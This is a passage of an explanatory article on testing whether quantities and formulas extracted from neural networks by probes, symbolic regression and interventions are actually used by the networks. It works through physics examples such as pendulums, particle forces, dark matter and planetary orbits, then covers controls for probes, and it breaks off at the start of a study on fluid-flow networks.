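# Testing whether knowledge extracted from neural networks is the knowledge they use

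## What it means for a network to contain knowledge and to use it

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable parameters, often millions of them. Training sets these parameters so that the network's outputs match a set of examples, and nobody writes down the rule by which the trained network reaches its answers. Researchers have therefore developed ways to extract something readable from trained networks: a formula, a physical quantity such as energy, or a concept such as a word's part of speech. They often conclude that the network uses what they extracted to produce its answers, but that conclusion needs to be tested separately.

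Take a pendulum. Its state at any moment consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. For a frictionless pendulum of unit mass and length, the energy is

E = ½ω² − g cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity, and E keeps the same value throughout the swing. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the pendulum's state one short time step ahead from its present state. The energy was neither an input nor a target. They then fitted a second, much simpler model to the network's internal numbers, and that model read off the energy almost perfectly. It is tempting to say that the network has discovered energy and predicts by means of it. What has the experiment shown?

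### Activations, probes and directions

A network computes its output layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. In a layer of 64 units, for example, each pendulum state produces 64 activations, which together form a vector h.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the activations, while leaving the network itself alone. The usual kind is linear:

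ŷ = w · h + b

Here ŷ is the probe's estimate of the quantity, w is a list of weights (one per activation) and b is a constant. Training picks w and b to make the errors small on examples whose true value y is known. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which corresponds to a weighted sum of the 64 activations. If the probe works, that sum rises and falls with the energy.

For a continuous quantity the usual score is R²:

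R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values and the sums run over examples that the probe did not see in training. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. When the score is high, the quantity is decodable, or present in the activations. Liao and Cao's energy probe scored 1.00.

Whether knowledge is present in this sense depends on the kind of probe. Liao and Cao also tested a version of the pendulum network with a layer of only two activations, where the energy score fell to about 0.003. The information was still there, because the two activations held the pendulum's state, which determines its energy. A linear probe could not recover the energy because a swing to the left has the same energy as its mirror image to the right, while a weighted sum of the activations that rises on one side falls on the other.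 A wider layer computes many different nonlinear functions of the state, and some weighted sum of them comes close to the energy. A more flexible probe might have recovered the energy even from the narrow layer, but the probe would then have done part of the calculation itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, accordingly describe inferring from a low score that a network does not encode a property as a misuse of probing.

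### Four claims

The sentence "the network has learned about energy" can mean any of four things:

1. The extracted statement is true of the world. A frictionless pendulum does conserve E.
2. The statement describes the network's input-output behaviour. If someone feeds the network's predictions back in as inputs, again and again, the energy of the predicted states stays constant.
3. The quantity is present in the activations. A probe can predict E from h on new data.
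4. The network uses the quantity. If someone changes the value of E inside the network, the output changes in the way that a change of energy implies.

A law can hold in the world without holding in a network's predictions. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, trained an ordinary network on 70 simulated swings and then ran it forward on its own predictions. Over the first third of a period, its path almost matched the correct one. Over about sixteen periods, the predicted pendulum's energy moved further from its starting value, and the largest departure grew 33-fold. The departure was still small at the end, about 0.009 on a scale where a pendulum released from the horizontal has energy 1, but it was still growing. Conservation of energy therefore describes this network's predictions only in the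 short run, at best.

A network can also use knowledge that is not quite true of the system it models. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) describes a network that assigns a single energy-like number to each state and computes the motion from the slopes of that number, following the equations of classical mechanics. Motion computed in this way keeps the number nearly constant. When the network was trained on recordings of a real pendulum, whose energy was not quite constant, its predictions still roughly conserved energy. "Energy is conserved" was therefore a fair description of the network but not quite true of the pendulum, even though the network used its energy-like number to make every prediction.

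Presence without use is the case that Liao and Cao set out to demonstrate. When they overwrote the energy reading inside their network with the reading from another state, the prediction hardly moved. The task explains why. Over a short time step Δt, the next state is approximately

θ′ = θ + ω Δt
ω′ = ω − g sin θ Δt

and energy appears nowhere in these equations. Angle and velocity together settle what happens next, and energy, which is itself a function of angle and velocity, adds nothing to them. The law can thus be true, the short-run predictions can respect it and the probe can score 1.00, all in a network that makes no use of energy.

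Use without easy decoding needs a different example from the pendulum. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts black shapes on a grid. They ran it on an image with two shapes and again with one shape removed. They then copied the activations at the remaining shape's position from the two-shape run into the same position in the one-shape run. In the middle layers this switched the answer from one to two, although a linear probe read the total count only poorly from such positions. In the final layers the probe's accuracy rose above 90 percent, but copying the activations no longer had any effect. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still gathering the count from many positions and that by the end the network has collected it elsewhere, though they call this account preliminary. The experiment covers one small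 network and 20 sets of images. It also replaces all the activations at a position at once, so it shows that they affect the answer but not which information in them is responsible.

### Why a probe cannot settle use

Belinkov's (2021) review of the probing literature, *Probing Classifiers*, is the standard source for the point that a network can contain information without using it. Belinkov traces the difficulty of showing use to the probing procedure. Researchers train the network on its own task, record its activations, and then train a probe to predict some other quantity from them. The network's own output plays no part in this last step, so the probe's score, however high, gives no information about what the later layers do with that quantity.

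Belinkov also reviews studies that went on to edit the activations, with differing results. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much. These findings are compatible because a network uses only some of its decodable properties, and the probe score alone does not show which ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recent language models. It splits activations into many separate components and compares the ones a probe weights most heavily with the ones to which the model's answer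 is most sensitive. Many of the heavily weighted components were mainly readouts and had little effect on the answer.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, explain how a network can contain a world model without using it. Suppose a layer's activations fall into two groups, that the first group holds a perfect model of the world, and that the later layers read only the second. A probe on the whole layer will find the model, but the model will not affect the output. They therefore add three conditions to decodability. An equally simple function should not be able to compute the quantity from the raw input (they call such a world model "learned") or from the output ("emergent"), and the quantity should affect what the network does ("causal"). The pendulum's energy meets the first two conditions, since no weighted sum of angle and velocity yields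 the energy either before or after the time step, but it does not meet the third.

Their example of a quantity that meets the causal condition is a single unit in a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The unit's activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

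Philosophers draw much the same division. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent the property. The last criterion is meant to explain errors. For example, a language model might reject a good sentence because it took the noun "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar criteria for information and use but drops misrepresentation, on the ground that it explains nothing by itself. This dispute matters little for testing, because a researcher who plants a wrong value in a network and then gets the matching wrong answer has shown both misrepresentation and use.

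### Formulas, edits, retraining and unfamiliar cases

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits given numbers. In the program PySR, as *SymTorch* (2026) describes it, each candidate formula is a tree of operators, variables and constants. The program keeps several populations of these trees, selects the fitter ones, and changes or recombines their parts. Longer formulas can usually fit better, so the program tracks both error and complexity and keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both. *DeSyR* (2026), a recent method for recovering equations, calls this set the empirical Pareto front. The researcher then chooses a formula from the set. Applied to the pendulum network's outputs, such a search might return −g sin θ for the angular acceleration. A good fit would support the claim about behaviour, but it would be much weaker evidence about the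 inside of the network, because the formula is a substitute with a different structure. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) warns that such substitutes can be highly unreliable as explanations of the original.

An intervention is an edit to a network's activations during a run, made to see what depends on them. It may remove the component along a probe's direction or replace it with the value from another input. A clear effect is evidence that the network uses the information, provided the edit has not disturbed other information. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of the information or have another route to the same answer.

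Fine-tuning means further training an already trained network on a new task. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT, which was originally trained largely to fill in missing words, is given an extra output layer and trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Fine-tuning can serve as a test of knowledge because a network that has learned a law should pick up new tasks that depend on it. But fine-tuning also changes the network being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports that it can overwrite physical structure that a probe had recovered from the unaltered network.

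A test is out of distribution when its cases differ systematically from the training data. Its purpose is to expose shortcuts, which are regularities that give right answers on the training data but fail on other cases where the real law still holds. A well-known shortcut for the pendulum is to treat the period as fixed, regardless of the width of the swing. Compared with the tiniest swings, the period is only about 0.2 percent longer at 10 degrees either side of the vertical, but 18 percent longer at 90 degrees. A network trained only on narrow swings could do very well with this shortcut, and testing it on wide swings would reveal the error.

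### Why physics is a good testing ground

In all of these examples, someone already knew the right answer. The energy of a pendulum has an exact formula, and Kemunto and colleagues' reference simulation held the energy constant to about ten decimal places, so researchers can immediately see any error in an extracted value or law. They can also control which shortcuts are available by choosing the training data.

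Wetzel and colleagues note that checking whether a network's features match a concept one already has in mind is usually easy, but finding a new concept without any initial idea of it is usually very difficult. Belinkov similarly notes that probes can detect only properties that somebody defined beforehand. Most successes on textbook laws involve the easier task of checking for a known concept.

The same questions arise when an AI system may hold information that its overseers cannot independently check, the situation that motivates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. An overseer who reads an answer from the system's activations would need to know whether the answer is true and whether the system acts on it, but would have no known law to compare it with.

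## Extracting a formula and putting it back into the network

A direct way to test whether a formula describes part of a network is to replace that part with the formula and run the network again. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues developed a procedure for this in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They tested it on simulated particles moving under forces they had chosen, then applied it to dark matter, for which nobody knew the right formula.

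### The procedure

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and has two trainable parts, an edge model and a node model. The edge model takes the properties of two particles (such as their masses, charges and positions) and computes a message from one to the other, in the form of a list of numbers. The network adds up all the messages arriving at a particle, and the node model uses this sum and the particle's own properties to predict the particle's acceleration. The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on a body, divided by its mass, gives its acceleration. But training compares only the predicted accelerations with the right answers, so the messages could be anything that leads to good predictions.

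The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network to predict accelerations.
2. Force the messages to be compact during training.
3. Record the inputs and outputs of each part, and use symbolic regression to fit a formula to each part separately.
4. Put the formulas in place of the parts, and refit their constants to the original data.

Fitting the parts separately makes the search much smaller. If each part requires a search through a billion formulas, a search for both at once has to cover a billion times a billion combinations. Cranmer and colleagues also searched the raw data for six particles without a network, but this returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

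For the second step they compared four kinds of network. The standard network had messages of 100 numbers and no constraint. The bottleneck network's messages had only as many numbers as the space has dimensions, two or three. The L1 network's messages also had 100 numbers, but training penalised their absolute size, which drives most of them towards zero. The KL network added noise to its messages, and training penalised every number that carried information through the noise.

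In the third step, Cranmer and colleagues chose, from the candidates of different lengths that the search returned, the formula at which the error fell most, in proportion, for each unit of added length. For a force that weakens as 1/r in two dimensions, three neighbouring candidates for one component of the message were:

(10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r², with an average error of 2.48
(4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r², with an average error of 0.47
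(4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238, with an average error of 0.42

Here Δx and Δy are the x and y displacements between the two particles, r is the distance between them, and m₂ is the sender's mass. The error falls steeply from the first formula to the second but barely falls from the second to the third, so the rule selects the second. That formula has the right form for a 1/r force, whose x and y components are proportional to Δx/r² and Δy/r².

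### Why the messages should match the forces

Cranmer and colleagues also gave an argument for expecting forces in the messages. Write e_ij for the message from particle j to particle i, f_ij for the true force, v_i for the receiver's own properties and φ for the node model. Leave mass aside, so that acceleration equals total force, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With a single sender,

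φ(v_i, e_ij) = f_ij

and with several senders,

φ(v_i, Σ e_ij) = Σ f_ij = Σ φ(v_i, e_ij)

Applying φ to a sum of messages therefore gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results, so φ is linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, this linear map can be inverted to get the message from the force, so each component of the message must be a weighted sum of the components of the true force. In two dimensions, the messages could be the forces themselves, or the forces rotated, stretched or skewed.

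The argument does not fully determine the messages. The linear map may depend on the receiver's properties, including its mass. A network could therefore send forces and have the node model divide by the receiver's mass, or send each sender's contribution to the acceleration and have the node model pass on the total. *SymTorch*, which reran the force experiments in 2026, found that its formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² laws did not contain the receiver's mass, and gives this freedom as the explanation. A network trained on a fixed number of particles can also add the same constant to every message, because the node model can subtract the known total. Cranmer and colleagues therefore accepted formulas with an extra constant.

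With 100 components the last step of the argument fails, because many different messages can then lead to the same force.

### Which networks yielded the force law

To test the argument, Cranmer and colleagues took the message components that varied most (or, for the KL network, the most informative ones) and fitted each one as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the R² of these fits. A tick means that symbolic regression also recovered the right force law.

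| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
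| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The bottleneck network yielded the law in all eight systems, the L1 network in six, the KL network in four and the standard network in none.

Networks with more force-like messages did not always predict more accurately. On springs in two dimensions, the standard and bottleneck networks had almost the same prediction error (0.047 and 0.046), but their messages fitted the forces with R² scores of 0.032 and 1.000, respectively. On charges in three dimensions, the L1 network made the most accurate predictions, but its messages fitted the forces worst.

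Despite the scores near zero, the standard network's messages must contain the information needed to work out the total force. A particle's acceleration depends on its neighbours, and the node model receives information about them only through the messages. Cranmer and colleagues predicted messages from forces, whereas an ordinary probe would predict forces from messages. Their low scores therefore show only that the messages don't hold this information in a few components that are each a weighted sum of forces.

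Cranmer and colleagues succeeded on the charges with a different design, a network that adds up single numbers into a total energy and derives the motion from it, as in the Hamiltonian networks of Greydanus and colleagues. The formula they extracted for a pair of charges contained the term 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which is the correct form of electric potential energy. Its other terms do not depend on position, so they do not affect the motion.

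*SymTorch* reran the experiment in 2026 with the same four forces in two dimensions, fitting formulas to two message components for each force. The bottleneck network again succeeded every time, as did a new variant that removes the least variable message components during training. The standard network, from which Cranmer and colleagues had recovered no law, now gave the right form for four of the eight components. The KL network yielded the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law in 2020, and the 1/r² law but not the 1/r law in the rerun. The finding that a bottleneck makes the messages readable is therefore well supported, but a single success or failure with the other networks is weak evidence.

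### A formula for dark matter

The application to dark matter used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity, a measure of how much denser the matter there is than average, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. Cranmer and colleagues trained an L1 network, and only one of its 100 message components varied noticeably. From this component and the node model they extracted

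δ_i = C₁ + e_i / (C₂ + C₃M_i), with e_i = Σ (C₄ + M_j) / (C₅ + (C₆d_ij)^C₇)

where δ_i is the overdensity of halo i, M stands for mass, d_ij is the distance to neighbour j, the sum runs over the neighbours and the Cs are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088. A formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121, and always guessing the same value gave 0.421.

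Cranmer and colleagues point out that the formula makes some physical sense, since heavier and nearer neighbours count for more. It is also less novel than it looks, because the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight hardly changes up to a certain distance and then drops sharply, much like the fixed radius in the hand-designed formula. The evidence that the formula is a law, and not just a good fit to one simulation, is its accuracy and a test, described below, on halos not used in training. The researchers could not confirm the formula by comparing it with a force law they had put in themselves, as they had done for springs and charges.

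### Sun-centred angles and Newton's gravitation

Two projects on the solar system show how much the result of an extraction can owe to the design of the network.

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet. Its first half compresses observations of a system into a few numbers, and its second half answers a question about the system using only these numbers and the question. In the best-known example, the observations were the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and the network predicted the same two angles at later times. After training, its two internal numbers were weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The network had switched to a Sun-centred description, although its training data contained no Sun-centred angles.

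Iten and colleagues wanted to avoid building in physics, but three of their choices together made this outcome very likely. They allowed exactly two internal numbers, let these change only by a constant amount per time step, learned in training, and simulated the planets on circular orbits around the Sun. On such orbits, the Sun-centred angles advance at a steady rate, and so does any weighted sum of them. The direction of Mars as seen from Earth changes unevenly, since Mars regularly appears to slow down and move backwards. Requiring steady change therefore ruled out the Earth-centred description and left the Sun-centred one.

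SciNet has an advantage over an ordinary probing experiment because its second half receives information about the observations only through a few internal numbers. A quantity found in those numbers is therefore hard to dismiss as a by-product. In another example, two particles collide and the network has to predict the path of one from the path of the other. Iten and colleagues gave it a single internal number, which tracked the total angular momentum, a quantity the collision conserves. The evidence that the network uses this quantity is much stronger than it was for the energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network.

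Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed the requirement of steady change. They assumed only that the internal numbers follow some differential equation, which a further network learns. To choose how many internal numbers to use, they trained several versions and kept the smallest that still predicted well. On the same simulated orbits, the internal numbers were again weighted sums of the Sun-centred angles, and the learned rates of change were nearly constant. This is better evidence of discovery than SciNet's result, because the researchers had not imposed steady change. In three further examples, on gravity and quantum mechanics, the internal numbers were again mixtures of the textbook quantities. For example, for a body moving under gravity, each was a weighted sum of distance and velocity.

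Li, Gu and Wu could recognise these mixtures because they knew what to look for. To separate them, they had to assume that the equations were of second order, like Newton's, which describe accelerations. This worked for gravity and the Schrödinger equation but not for their fourth example, an atom with spin in a magnetic field. Their work is therefore closer to checking for a known concept than to finding a new one.

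Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, worked with real trajectories. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and kept three further years for testing. They did not supply the masses. Each body had one adjustable number, which training set together with the rest of the network. Symbolic regression on the edge model then returned

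F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation.

Lemos and colleagues are open about what they had built in:

- Newton's second law, because the network divides the total message at each body by that body's adjustable number, which makes the number play the part of mass
- Newton's third law, because the message in one direction is always the negative of the message in the other
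- independence of location, because the network sees only displacements between bodies
- independence of direction, which they encouraged by rotating the data at random during training
- spherical coordinates and logarithms of distances and forces, which made the very different scales of the solar system manageable

The method still had to find how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. This was a substantial discovery, since the data were real and the masses unknown, but the network had the framework of classical mechanics from the start. Lemos and colleagues write that the rediscovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

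They then replaced the edge model with the formula and trained the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so a network can learn the mass only from its effect on the motion of other bodies.

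### When the formula is better than the network

In their dark-matter work, Cranmer and colleagues hid the densest 20 percent of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula, which had the same form as before. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training halos to 0.142 on the hidden ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. Lemos and colleagues likewise found that their formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network they had extracted it from. The network's orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months.

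Such results are good evidence that the formula describes the world, because a formula that had merely captured accidents of the training data would be unlikely to stay accurate on denser halos. But they are evidence against the network computing the formula. Two devices that compute the same function make the same errors everywhere. The dark-matter network was more accurate than the formula on halos like those in its training data and much less accurate on others, so it must have been computing something else, which the formula approximates on the training data. The formula's better accuracy on unfamiliar halos probably comes from the search, which prefers short formulas and so discards irregular details of what the network learned, some of which are errors. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the constants to the halo data, so only the form of the final formula came from the network.

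Better generalisation does not prove that a formula is exactly right, either. *SymTorch* contains an example based on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. The data were ten measured quantities, each a weighted sum of the three true variables, and the network had to compress these to three internal numbers and predict how they change. The network predicted better than the extracted formulas on the trajectory used for training, but the formulas did much better on 200 trajectories with other starting points. Yet the formulas differed from the Lorenz equations. *SymTorch* attributes this partly to the network's arbitrary choice of coordinates, which are some linear mixture of the true ones, and partly to the network's own errors. The coordinates cannot explain the whole difference, because two of the three extracted formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz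 equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates cannot increase that number.

### What a substitution can test

A strict substitution test would use the constants that best fit the network, leave the other parts unchanged, and compare the outputs case by case before and after the swap. If the constants are refitted to the data instead, the formula and the rest of the network form a new model, and its success is stronger evidence about the world than about the original network. When Lemos and colleagues retrained the masses, they were improving their physics, and the better masses do not show that the old edge model had been computing Newton's formula.

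*SymTorch* reports both stages for the Lorenz network. Swapping in the formulas raised the mean squared error on a later stretch of the training trajectory from 8.2 to 15.7. Further training of the surrounding parts reduced it to 12.7. All three errors are tiny compared with the variance of the data, about 8,600, so the formulas closely approximated the part they replaced, at least for inputs similar to the training data.

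The test also needs a baseline. In another experiment, *SymTorch* replaced layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with sets of formulas, and compared the result with skipping the same layers. The formulas consistently did less damage, so they had captured some of what the layers do. Without this comparison, a small loss of accuracy could have meant only that the layers hardly mattered, especially as the experiment started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage.

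Even a perfect match would show only that the formula gives the same outputs as the replaced part for the same inputs, not that it follows the same steps. Wetzel and colleagues call this a functional rather than a mechanistic interpretation.

### Checks on the search itself

Symbolic regression searches over formulas, so it always returns one, even when there is no law to find. *SymTorch* applied it to the sums that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave for pairs of three-digit numbers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was among the candidates, but the selection rule picked a longer one containing a sine and the reciprocal of x₀ − 70.16. *SymTorch* interprets such extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, but a flexible search could also have produced them by fitting a handful of irregular mistakes. Systematic errors would be a much more plausible explanation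 if the same terms reappeared with new pairs of numbers.

The first check is therefore to repeat the extraction with new data, newly trained networks and a second search program. Cranmer and colleagues' appendix lists as a failure a formula for springs in three dimensions, which they extracted from a KL network with the program Eureqa, but their table of successes, for which they used PySR, includes the same case. The false laws of gravitation that Vafa and colleagues extracted from a transformer in 2025 fail this check, because the law differed from one sample to the next.

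Testing a formula on a range of inputs that the search did not use can show that it is only partly right. The failed spring formula was 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. The correct one multiplies a similar sum by (1 − 1/r), because the simulated springs had a natural length of 1. When the distance r between the particles is large, this factor is close to 1 and the two formulas nearly agree. When r is less than 1, the simulated spring pushes the particles apart, but the failed formula still predicts that they attract.

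Checking a formula's units requires no new data. *SymTorch* lists m₂(Δy + 0.435 + Δx)/r³ among its successful recoveries of the 1/r² law. Since 0.435 is added to two lengths, it must also be a length, but an inverse-square law contains no such length. The formula is close to the truth, but calling it a success was a judgement. Someone who did not know the law would have had to decide whether the 0.435 belonged in it.

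A formula can also inherit an error from the network that no check on the search will reveal. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) addresses this for networks that estimate how probable data are under given parameter values. Before fitting a formula, the method checks that the network has preserved the parameters.

Finally, researchers can run the whole procedure on data that contain no law, for instance by shuffling the outputs so that they no longer belong to their inputs. If the resulting formula scores about as well as the original one, the original score was worthless. An early and famous claim of automated discovery would have benefited from a test of this kind. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson reported that symbolic regression had found conservation laws in recordings of pendulums and other devices, without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer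 (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the score by which the search was supposed to recognise a law. For two measured variables x and y, it compared the observed ratio of their changes, dx/dy, with a ratio calculated from the candidate formula f:

(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

Multiplying the denominator by dx/dy gives the numerator, so the ratio equals dx/dy whatever f is. For systems with more than two variables, every formula therefore got a perfect result on the published score. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of an oscillator, where all the formulas they tried got the same score.

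Since the search had nevertheless found correct laws, they concluded that Schmidt and Lipson had probably used a different score from the one they published. The likeliest candidate rewards formulas that satisfy

dy/dt · ∂f/∂y + y · ∂f/∂x = 0

where x is now a position and y its velocity. Energy satisfies this equation as a consequence of Hamilton's equations of motion, so a search with this score already has a piece of classical mechanics built into it. The square of the energy satisfies the equation too, as does any other smooth function of it, and only the preference for short formulas would lead the search to the energy itself. *Science* rejected the comment, but the algebra is easy to check. The reconstruction also explains a failure in the original work: with the opposite sign, the score can find the Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy) of some simple systems but not of a double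 pendulum, and Schmidt and Lipson had not found that one.

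## Checking a probe against networks that learned nothing relevant

Like a search for formulas, a probe always returns a result. To interpret its score, researchers need to know what the probe would have scored if the network had learned nothing relevant.

A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing, provided the quantity is easy to compute from the input. A good control is to train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Training the probe on the raw inputs is not enough, because even random layers compute many nonlinear functions of their inputs, and a weighted sum of these could come close to a quantity such as a pendulum's energy.

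A flexible probe can also learn the task itself and use the activations only to tell examples apart. Training it on random labels shows how well it can do this.

Finally, a probe may score well on a quantity only because it is correlated with another one that the network tracks. In a fluid that is slowing down, for example, many quantities fall together, so a probe could predict all of them from activations that tracked only the elapsed time. To check for this, researchers can compare examples that share the same value of the other quantity. They can also train a second network on similar data that doesn't follow the law. If a probe does as well on that network, learning the law did not make the quantity readable.

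### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word by a list of numbers which depends on the surrounding words. The real task for their probes was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

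selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units cut the score on random tags to 80.6 percent but barely changed the score on real tags, which was 97.2 percent.

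The larger probe also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the right tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them itself, which would mean that the combination didn't come from ELMo.

Selectivity can also change the comparison between networks. With a linear probe, tagging accuracy was barely higher on ELMo's second layer than on a network with untrained layers (96.6 against 96.3 percent), but selectivity was much higher (31.4 against 20.6). Individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe that still finds the right tags must be relying on something else. Training had a clearer effect on accuracy in a task that depends more on context, which was to find the word to which another word is grammatically attached.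 The simplest probe scored 79.9 percent on the untrained layers and 89.7 and 84.5 percent on ELMo's two layers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. It does not follow that the layers learned it, since even the untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6. (They did receive ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so the network as a whole was not ignorant of words.)

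*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures only the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, got 74.5 percent of the random tags right and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers suggests that the control score also depends on how easily the probe can recognise individual words from the activations, so the same probe could score differently on different activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly one can encode the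 labels with the help of the activations, which penalises a probe that has to memorise.

Random labels remain useful when researchers design them to test a particular suspicion. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps predict them. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

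### A statistical test with untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to emotional scenes, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance successes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks have similar problems, and proposes a test. Researchers make B copies of the network with random weights, train the same probe on each, and calculate

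p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the real one. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This is probably because sentiment depends largely on which words a review contains, and random layers preserve much of that information. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input.

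The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Much of the geographic information that the probe could read was therefore already in the embeddings. Training also produced the embeddings, so this comparison measures only what the later layers add. Measuring everything that training adds would require randomising the whole network.

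### Three studies of fluid flow

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, applied such controls to networks trained on simulated fluids. He pre-registered three studies, committing to the hypotheses, criteria and analysis code before opening the test data, and opened each test set only once. He labels results obtained under these rules confirmatory and results from his adaptive search for designs and hypotheses exploratory. The work covers only small networks and two-dimensional flow that gradually dies down, simulated on a 64 × 64 grid with one simulator. Modgil does not claim that the results carry over to three-dimensional flow, larger models or other data.

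He distinguishes three properties:

- **Decodability:** a linear probe can predict the quantity from the activations.
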